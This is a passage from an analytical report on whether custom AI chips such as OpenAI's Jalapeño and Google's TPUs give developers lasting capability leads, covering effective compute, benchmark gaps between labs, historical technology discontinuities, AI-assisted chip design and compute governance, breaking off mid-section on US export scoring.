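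A chip like this is the closest AI has come to a Bitcoin miner. Both become nearly worthless when the computation they were built for changes, which for this chip happens when the model changes. Taalas tries to limit the loss by changing only a couple of the masks that print the circuits for each new model, and it advertises two months from receiving a model to having the chip. A company that replaced its main model every six months would have four months to use each set of chips. If manufacturing took the usual six months, the chips would arrive just as the model was due for replacement.

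## Whether better chips have given one AI developer better models

A chip with a model built into it runs that model faster but doesn't make it more capable. To lead in capability, a developer has to use cheaper computation to build a better model, usually by doing more training for the same money. Google has had the longest to do this, having used its own AI chips since 2015. It took first place on one broad index of AI capability in February 2026, but OpenAI passed it two weeks later.

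### Effective compute

Training a large model takes so much arithmetic that researchers write the total in powers of ten. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The total doesn't show how well a developer used those operations. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

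Algorithmic efficiency is how much less computation a developer's methods need than an older method to produce an equally good model. If the developer's methods need a tenth as much, they can produce with 10²⁵ operations a model as good as the older method produces with 10²⁶.

Chips affect only the first factor, along with money and electricity:

training compute = the smaller of (money × operations per dollar) and (energy × operations per joule)

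So cheaper chips would not help a developer that has plenty of money but too little electricity.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, 44-fold by 2019. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, would have become 11 times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so together they would have given a developer 484 times as much effective compute for the same budget.

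### What a chip gain is worth in months

A developer with worse chips can wait for better methods. How long it waits depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates for language models.

They first needed a scale that covered both old and new models. Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly all of them right. Ho and colleagues therefore gave each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

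expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* describes how sharply scores on a test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65.

Next they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods to train models of different sizes, so differences in capability came from computation alone:

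*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The average value of *k* was 0.168. The other term, *b*, represents the quality of the methods and grew by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

A chip that multiplies training compute by *G* is then worth this much progress in methods:

years = ln *G* / ln 6

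A 1.9-fold gain equals about four months, and a hundredfold gain about 2.6 years. But the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Using only the second Llama family gives a factor of four, and using only the third gives 20.

| Gain in training compute | Efficiency grows 4× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2.9 months | 2.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 1.9× | 5.6 months | 4.3 months | 2.6 months |
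| 10× | 20 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 100× | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

Ho and colleagues' full range for how much better methods multiply efficiency each year runs from 1 to 50. A 1.9-fold chip gain gives a lead of two months if the multiplier is 50. If it is 1, methods don't improve at all, and waiting would never close the gap. Chip gains probably gave longer leads in the past. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, and at that pace a 1.9-fold gain gave a lead of about 15 months.

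The conversion assumes that both developers have the same budget and electricity and equally good methods, and that the chip can do training. A rival that spends 1.9 times as much immediately cancels a 1.9-fold lead in price-performance. A lead in performance per watt is harder to cancel by spending more if there is no more electricity for sale. The conversion doesn't apply to Google's first TPU, which was 15 times as fast as a GPU but only did inference, or to Jalapeño.

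Waiting for better methods is also a slow way to catch up, because rivals keep adding hardware. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, almost twice as much as better methods alone would explain. A 1.9-fold chip gain adds 0.168 × ln 1.9, or about 0.11 units, which leading developers would gain in about two and a half months. A hundredfold gain adds 0.77 units, which is about 17 months of progress and almost three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

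A very large lead in computation could be worth more than this, because some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. A developer with a hundred times its rivals' computation could use techniques that would do little for them. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this effect, so they assume that methods help equally at every scale.

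### Google's record

Of the three leading developers, only Google designs the chips it trains on. It uses TPUs for its Gemini models, while OpenAI relies on Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so no single chip design can explain its success.

Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method of Ho and colleagues with a different scale. By its scores, Google took the lead twice in the months shown here:

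| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

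Google's first lead lasted 23 days and its second lasted 14. Each score could be off by several points, so Google may not have been ahead in February. Either way, a decade of making its own chips had not put it far ahead.

Google then fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Anthropic was renting Google's chips. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Argon, released at the end of September, as Google's first model above its smaller "Flash" class in more than seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Argon 166 points on Epoch AI's index, against 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

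Argon is still evidence that compute matters. It scored above the trend of Google's earlier models, and the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, credited this to more compute and organisational investment. But a rival could also have added compute by buying more GPUs. The extra compute brought Google almost level with the leaders, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of that gain came from better or cheaper chips.

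Cheap computation didn't make Argon cheap to use, either. Artificial Analysis found that Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on its index. Argon's full price per output token is about half of Astra's, but Argon wrote 62,000 tokens per task, while Astra wrote 27,000. Without an introductory discount, each task would cost $3.98 with Argon and $3.26 with Astra.

### More computation, similar models

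If more training compute reliably produced a better model, the developer with the largest training run would usually lead. Epoch AI's estimates include some large exceptions:

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
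| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

xAI appears to have used almost eight times as much computation as OpenAI, for a model that scored slightly lower. At sixfold a year, an eightfold advantage should have been worth about 14 months. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reached a similar score about six months after xAI with an 86th of the computation. Ordinary progress in methods over six months would explain a reduction of only two- or threefold.

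Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures speculative, so the real difference could be much smaller. Training compute can also understate the total computation used to develop a model. A small model trained on a large model's output benefits from the computation used to develop the large one, so Ho and colleagues left such models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives more direct evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the best available when they came out, with less than 10²⁶ operations, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

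In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as earlier training, but only for "most" models. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more.

Kaplan also compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More computation in that stage normally lowers the loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, lists some of his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against about 0.902) but also a lower score on the index (137 against 149).

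The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In this stage, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A developer that used a better chip only to enlarge the first stage could therefore end up with a worse model than a developer that did the second stage well.

### How far apart the developers are

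Ho and colleagues found that in late 2025 the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months of progress. The next table gives more recent measurements. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only on hardware that its developer controls or approves.

| Who is behind whom | Lag | When | Source |
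|---|---|---|---|
| Google behind Anthropic | about 6 weeks | October 2026 | see below |
| Best open-weight model behind closed models | 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model behind closed models | 6 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Open-weight models behind closed models | 4 months on average | since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Lee and Barry |
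| Chinese models behind US models | 7 months on average | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

The first row is based on Argon's score, which equalled that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Fable 5.1's release at 1 September, and Google opened Argon to the public on 13 October. Raschka's own figures put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) is the source for the cybersecurity lag.

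Epoch AI reports that the gap between Chinese and US models has varied from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese developers have much less hardware, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone.

The lag between models depends on the test. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider it a mistake to compare models from every period on one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects what mattered to developers when someone wrote it. Release dates can also understate a developer's lead, because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

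By the earlier conversion, a 1.9-fold gain in training compute gives a lead about as long as the average gap between open-weight and closed models, and longer than the six weeks between Google and Anthropic. A chip with that advantage in training could decide which developer is first if their budgets and methods were equal, but it would not put the others years behind.

### Whether fast inference compounds

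Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction drawn so far between training, as one large computation, and inference, as something a developer does afterwards for customers. During reinforcement learning, a model has to write many attempts for the grader to score, and writing them is inference. A chip like Jalapeño could therefore help a developer produce better models even if it can't run the rest of training.

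Speed may matter as well as cost. Suppose each round of reinforcement learning has to wait for a 100,000-token answer. At each chip's top speed for one user in OpenAI's test, 1,000 rounds would take about a week on the GB300 and less than two days on Jalapeño. More GPUs would allow more attempts in each round but would not make any round shorter. The same limit protected Anton's lead. Developers can avoid some of the wait by starting new attempts while the longest ones are still running, although those attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

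Reinforcement learning has probably sped up progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score it tracks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. These models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. Faster inference also helps, because a model that writes four times as fast can write four times as much reasoning in the same time.

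But no exclusive chip caused the 2024 acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began that year, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes it to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, and the company then caught up. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic did so later. If so, OpenAI's lead of a year or more came from a new method, run on hardware that others could also buy.

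Automated research could also increase an inference lead. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, a developer with cheaper inference can run more AI researchers, which find better methods and use them to produce better AI researchers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR remains quite uncertain how to interpret it.

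METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have increased the computation available for testing its researchers' ideas. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The equation gives a rough idea of how much an inference chip's advantage could compound. Suppose AI does all the research labour and a chip lets one developer run 1.4 times as much of that labour, which is the lead estimated earlier for Jalapeño in late 2027. If the computation for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.4^0.55, or about 1.2. After a year, the developer would be about two and a half months ahead of where it would have been without the chip. The real gain would be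 smaller, because people still do part of the work and improving GPUs would shrink the hardware lead during the year.

A tenfold lead would be much more serious, because it would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, adding two and a half extra years of progress in a single year. Jalapeño comes close to this only when each user needs text very quickly, so the benefit depends on whether AI researchers need to work fast one step at a time or can work slowly in large numbers.

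Developers disagree about how much research AI is already automating. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that AI had automated some parts of the work but people remained involved. A few weeks later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

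A shortage of compute for experiments could limit AI progress more than a shortage of AI labour. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he credits algorithms with most of the recent progress. Developers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments, and those experiments need chips that can train models. Under Greenblatt's equation, if AI did all the labour, a chip that cut the cost of both experiments and AI labour by a factor of 1.9 would speed up progress 1.9-fold, while one that cut only the cost of labour by that factor would speed it up about 1.4-fold.

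## Forecasts of a sudden lead from new chips

No special-purpose chip has yet put one developer's AI models years ahead of everyone else's, but a future one might. A forecaster could start with how often other technologies have leapt ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts, which also studied chess ratings, searched 37 technology trends for such leaps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and an Egyptian pyramid.

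### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress. If the record height for a building has been rising by 2 metres a year and a new building beats it by 100 metres, that is a 50-year discontinuity. For trends that grow by a steady percentage, AI Impacts compares ratios instead of differences. It calls a jump robust only if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Five more events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 seemed to cause jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to be sure.

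On average, the trends studied by AI Impacts (2015) had about a 0.1% chance per year of a robust jump equal to a century of progress, or 1% per decade. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because its researchers mostly chose trends where they expected to find jumps.

None of the trends measured computing hardware. The closest were chess ratings, AlexNet's error rate in image recognition, and telecommunications performance. None of these jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress, but the chess ratings leave out Deep Blue, and the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet.

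A century of progress is also a strange measure for chips, because they improve so fast. The performance per dollar of AI supercomputers has recently grown by 32% a year. At that rate, a century of progress would multiply it by about a trillion, and ten years would multiply it by 16. A chip ten times as good as everything else would be only eight years ahead, so it wouldn't count even as a ten-year discontinuity, though the lead would still matter to its owner's competitors.

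### Choosing the measure

The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure. For a 140-character message, the first transatlantic cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But it needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per weight of explosive, but they may not have been cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

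The choice of trend line matters as much. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a trend that assumes steady or exponential growth in ship size. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits this acceleration. The choice of period can also create jumps. Land speed records contain no jump of more than ten years if researchers fit one straight line to the whole history, but four if they divide it into several trends.

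Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts found 32 century-sized jumps, including doubtful ones, in 16 trends of this kind, and none in six trends that measured roughly how well a product did its main job. An AI chip's top speed for one user is a feature, while the work it does per dollar or per watt is closer to its main job. Jalapeño's leads over the same Nvidia system fit this pattern, at 104 times on the first kind of measure and 1.7 times on the second.

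Some large jumps happen when a steadily improving technology becomes good enough for a new use. Planes got faster from 1903 onwards, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner. Grace argues that people who tracked rocket progress could have predicted the similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew.

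AI chips could produce a jump like this. Taalas's chips, which have a model built into them, already generate text many times faster than Jalapeño, but only with a small model. If the chips improved gradually until they could hold a leading model, the top speed of leading models would jump. Competitors could anticipate this by tracking how large a model the chips can hold.

### More hardware and human-level AI

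AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews reasons to expect a sudden jump in progress around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Several of these reasons depend on hardware.

One argument for a sudden lead compares humans with other apes. Humans have larger brains and can do physics, which other apes cannot. If brain size explains much of that difference, AI might also become disproportionately more capable when it runs on more hardware. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it, so capability would jump only if developers suddenly became able to use far more.

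A special-purpose chip could provide that opportunity, so the reply is weaker against chips than against ordinary hardware growth. But the chip would have to be extraordinary. By the estimate in the previous section, even a hundredfold gain in training compute equals only about 17 months of recent progress, unless some methods work much better at very large scale.

Another argument for a sudden lead is that training an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that had just trained the first human-level system could use the same hardware to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts answers that these copies would mostly replace copies of a slightly worse system, much as a new audio player replaces an older one on millions of computers. An exclusive inference chip doesn't change this much, because its owner could already have run more copies of the previous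 model than anyone else.

AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump convincing, though it considered the question open. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress in any technology. After the larger survey, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

### How much AI helped with Jalapeño

These historical rates come from a time when people designed all the chips. OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño, and Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that the company cut the typical development time in half. The size of the saving depends on when the clock starts and stops:

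| What the clock measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, initial design to tape-out | 9 months | OpenAI |
| Jalapeño, first hiring to tape-out | about 16 months | Shan and colleagues |
| Jalapeño, initial design to first chips | about 15 months | see below |
| Typical advanced chip, first circuit code to working chip | about 18 months | *Defying Moore* |

The third row allows a fairer comparison with the typical time in *Defying Moore*. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI had spent three months working with real chips by late August 2026, so the chips must have arrived in about May, six months after tape-out. On that measure, Jalapeño took only about three months less than a typical chip. The saving may be somewhat larger, because OpenAI's initial design probably began before anyone wrote circuit code.

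AI doesn't fully explain the speed either. OpenAI says its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", but it also credits Broadcom's experience in turning designs into working chips. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said engineers gave the models components that people had already optimised. The models then used large amounts of computation to search for better settings, which he said made the components much smaller and saved weeks of work.

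According to OpenAI, AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix circuits by 10% and its vector circuits, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8%. Designers can fit about 11% more of the smaller matrix circuits into the same space. Ordinary AI hardware gains that much performance per dollar in four or five months. The benefit is probably smaller for a language model, because memory often limits its speed.

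AI may have helped more with the software. A new chip needs programs written for it, and OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to get three open-weight models running fast on Jalapeño within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI's programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Nvidia's customers have long had a good reason to stay with its GPUs because so much software already exists for them. If AI can rewrite that software for other chips in a few weeks, every rival chip becomes easier to adopt, not only OpenAI's.

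### What faster design leaves unchanged

Even if a developer could design a chip instantly, it would wait about six months for the first chips, and longer if it revised them, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño. Better design tools don't speed up manufacturing, but AI can find mistakes before tape-out, which could avoid a whole extra round of it.

The finished chip also needs memory. Jalapeño uses HBM4, which Shan and colleagues think comes from Samsung. Nvidia and AMD need the same type of memory for their newest GPUs, so a developer that designs a chip in half the time still has to compete with them for it. The developer also has to test whether the chips work reliably in large numbers. OpenAI was still doing this in August, three months after the first chips arrived.

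The chips also need electricity. Data-centre operators can install chips much faster than they can get a new connection to the power grid, so some generate power on site with gas turbines. xAI did this at its Colossus 2 data centre, where the grid connection lagged far behind the company's needs.

Amdahl's law also applies to chip projects, where speeding up one stage can save no more than the time that stage takes. OpenAI began hiring Jalapeño's team in mid-2024 and should receive most of the chips at the end of 2027, about 42 months later. Design took nine of those months. If it had taken twice as long and everything else had simply moved back, the project would have lasted 51 months, so halving the design time saved less than a fifth of the total. Reducing the remaining nine months to zero would save just over a fifth of the 42 months.

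### Cheap chips for narrow tasks

Some people expect a much larger effect. They argue that custom hardware can often run a narrow AI task 10 to 1,000 times as fast as general-purpose hardware, and that such chips are rare only because designing them is slow and expensive. If AI made design cheap, a developer could order a new chip for each new kind of model.

A sorting chip shows where such large gains could come from. Bubble sort is a simple method that puts numbers in order by comparing neighbours and swapping any pair in the wrong order. An ordinary processor that compares one pair at a time needs about 500,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers. A custom chip with a comparison circuit between every two neighbours could compare many pairs at once and finish in about 1,000 rounds, a 500-fold improvement. But a better sorting program needs only about 10,000 comparisons on the ordinary processor,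 which cuts the chip's advantage to about tenfold.

Supporters of the forecast also point to past gains in AI. Better software, followed by GPUs and then Google's TPU, made neural networks run perhaps 100 to 400 times as fast as they did in simple programs on CPUs. However, anyone can now get most of that speedup by buying an Nvidia GPU, so a new chip can add less.

Cheap chip design would make more difference to tasks that chip companies have neglected. Based on figures from the consulting firm IBS, a 2-nanometre design would still cost about $257 million if AI did all the software and verification for free. A laboratory that needed only 1,000 chips would pay $257,000 in design costs per chip, the price of six to nine Nvidia B200 GPUs. A hundredfold speed-up would justify that price if the work could keep the chips busy, but a fivefold speed-up would not. Older manufacturing processes are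 far cheaper, as the DES-cracking machine showed.

AI could well lead to more machines like Anton, each far ahead at one scientific or commercial task. It's less likely to produce a new chip for every leading AI model, because developers would often replace the model before the factory delivered the chip.

### A new program for every problem

Specialised software, unlike a specialised chip, can be used without waiting for a factory to make it. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked AI agents to write a separate program for each of 189 families of logic problems known as SAT problems. Solving one means deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true. Companies use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking software and circuits, and normally rely on one general solver for every kind of formula.

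For each family, the agent received 80% of the formulas and wrote a solver from scratch, testing and improving it as it went. The researchers then evaluated the solver on the other 20%. Some solvers recognised the original puzzle behind a formula. In one family, for example, the puzzle was whether a certain number of rooks could fit on a chessboard, and the solver could answer by counting the rows.

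Including the time to check their answers, the specialised solvers were on average five times as fast as the best of four competition-winning solvers for each family. They matched or beat that solver on 64% of the families. Each one cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to write. Improving at 32% a year, ordinary hardware would take almost six years to provide a fivefold gain at the same price.

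Green and colleagues think this approach works best when a task has several distinct kinds of input, a clear measure of success and answers that a computer can check. They don't apply it to chips, and they note that tape-out costs far more than writing a program. But parts of chip design also have clear measures of success, such as circuit area, and a SAT solver can help check that a smaller circuit does the same job as the original. AI is therefore likely to be good at improving well-defined components, as it was with Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, before it is good at choosing what kind of chip to build.

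Cheap specialised software is mostly a threat to a chip owner. A competitor with ordinary processors might use it to erase a fivefold lead in an afternoon, if the task suits such software and the software doesn't run as well on the owner's chip.

### Software before chips

If AI can improve software and chips, it could speed up its own progress. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough research note, compares three ways this might happen. AI could write better software for training and running AI, design better chips, or work with robots to build more chips. Forethought expects the change from human-driven to AI-driven progress to be most sudden in software and least sudden in chip production.

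| Work that AI takes over | Main delay before it helps to build better AI | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | about 3 months to train a leading model | 2–20× |
| Chip technology | many months to bring designs into factories and make enough chips | 2–4×, or 4–14× with a perfect GPU design |
| Chip production | years to build factories | probably the smallest |

Another reason, besides the delays, is that Forethought expects AI to take over software work more quickly than work on chip technology, because software tasks are entirely digital, less varied and better represented in existing data. Chip design is digital too, but much of the relevant knowledge isn't online. Building chips requires physical work, which robots can't learn from text alone.

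The speed-ups are guesses, and those for chips come from interviews about a hypothetical AI that designs chips and thinks 100 times as fast as a person. The interviewees thought it might increase computation per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year. A perfect GPU might do 10 to 100 times as much computation per dollar as today's. If one developer had such a GPU and ordinary hardware kept improving by 32% a year, the lead would last 8 to 17 years. But ordinary hardware would probably improve faster than that if Nvidia's engineers had similar AI.

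Forethought thinks the software loop will probably start first. If it quickly produced much more capable AI, that AI could then take over chip design very suddenly and perhaps shorten some of the delays in manufacturing. In that case, the developer with the better chips would already have had a large lead in software, which the chips would extend.

### Who gains from faster design

Faster chip design tends to shorten a lead if everyone can design faster. Suppose a rival starts work on its own chip the day the leader's chip enters use. If design takes 18 months and manufacturing takes six, the leader stays ahead for two years. If AI halves the design time, the rival catches up in 15 months.

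If the leader keeps the design tools to itself, its lead grows slowly. Suppose it finishes a new chip every 15 months, its rival takes 24 months, and each chip is 1.5 times as good as the one before. The leader's advantage then grows by about 13% a year, reaching 1.8-fold after five years. This assumes that both design one chip at a time, but a company can release chips more often by developing several at once, as OpenAI is doing.

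So far, OpenAI has shared its tools. In November 2026, about a year after Jalapeño's tape-out, OpenAI announced that it had used the same approach to improve AMD's chips. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports a 14% gain on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD and OpenAI reportedly did a year's worth of development in less than five months. AMD sells its GPUs to many AI developers, so OpenAI's competitors can also benefit. OpenAI has its own reason to help because it depends on AMD as a supplier, according to its head of hardware, quoted by Axios.

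OpenAI is also working with Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes a model that would operate this software itself. If Synopsys's customers can use the model, companies with less experience of chip design would probably gain the most, because they have more to learn.

Leading developers' models have recently been only weeks or months apart. If the leader kept its best chip-designing AI private, a close rival would probably have AI just as good at chip design by the time the leader's chip came back from the factory.

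The leader might gain more by finishing its design early and reserving factory capacity and memory before anyone else. A rival could then finish an equally good design a few months later and still wait a year or more for enough chips. The length of that wait would determine how long the lead lasted.

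## What chip-driven leads mean for compute governance

A developer with a good chip design still needs a foundry and a memory maker, and governments can question and regulate both. Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or information about it, to govern AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for it, and argues that hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Two people can't use a chip's full capacity at the same time, but anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

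Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make AI hardware governable. It is detectable, because a leading model needs thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, only a few firms can make it. When they wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, so a government could learn a lot from one company's sales. It learns less from those sales when AI developers use custom chips instead.

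### What custom chips change

Efficient chips make a given amount of computation harder to detect, but they do more to hide a small project than a leading one. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. Chips that did ten times as much computation per watt would need only about 2.5 megawatts for the same work, which is much easier to hide inside an ordinary industrial site. A developer trying to stay ahead would probably still use the full 25 megawatts and do ten times as much computation, so its site would remain visible.

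An inspector could still misjudge what a visible data centre can do. One way to estimate its output is

operations = power × operations per joule × time × share of peak speed achieved

If an inspector assumes that a building holds GPUs, but its chips are actually ten times as efficient, the inspector's estimate of its compute will be a tenth of the true figure.

Custom chips also make it harder to deny a developer computing power. A government can order Nvidia or a cloud company to refuse a customer, but this does not work against a developer that has already installed its own chips. The government then has to regulate the developer directly or act earlier, through the foundry that makes the chips. Some proposals would build controls into the chips, such as limits on how many can be linked together. Nvidia could cover most of the market by adding these controls, but Google, Amazon and OpenAI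 would each have to add them to their own designs.

Chips that a company keeps for its own use are harder to count than chips it sells. In their survey of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found few of Google's TPUs, because Google uses them in its own data centres and publishes little about where they are. The survey as a whole covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

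Of the properties that make compute governable, custom chips weaken the concentration of the supply chain least. Jalapeño has no sales record, but TSMC makes it and Samsung probably supplies its memory. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Both depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator could therefore count in-house chips in two ways, from the foundry's deliveries and from shipments of the high-bandwidth memory that most AI chips use. Chips that keep a model in on-chip memory, as Groq's do, would appear only in the foundry's deliveries.

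### Counting operations, dollars or chips

Some laws classify models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A faster chip doesn't change which models the law covers, because the same training run takes the same number of operations on any hardware.

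A threshold set in dollars would let a developer with a more cost-efficient chip do more computation without being covered. Suppose a law covers every training run that costs more than $50 million, and that this amount buys 10²⁵ operations on GPUs. A developer whose chip does ten times as many operations per dollar could reach 10²⁶ operations before the law applied. A threshold set in number of chips would have the same gap if the new chip were ten times as fast.

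Sastry and colleagues treat measures of training and measures of hardware as separate but complementary. Officials can check a developer's reported training compute against the most its hardware could have performed, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time available. So even a law written in terms of operations works better if officials know how fast the chips are.

Better training methods weaken a legal threshold based on operations more than better chips do. If methods cut the computation needed sixfold a year, and a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train this year, an equally capable model will take less than 2 × 10²⁴ next year and fall below the law's threshold.

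### How US export rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, scores the hardware. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

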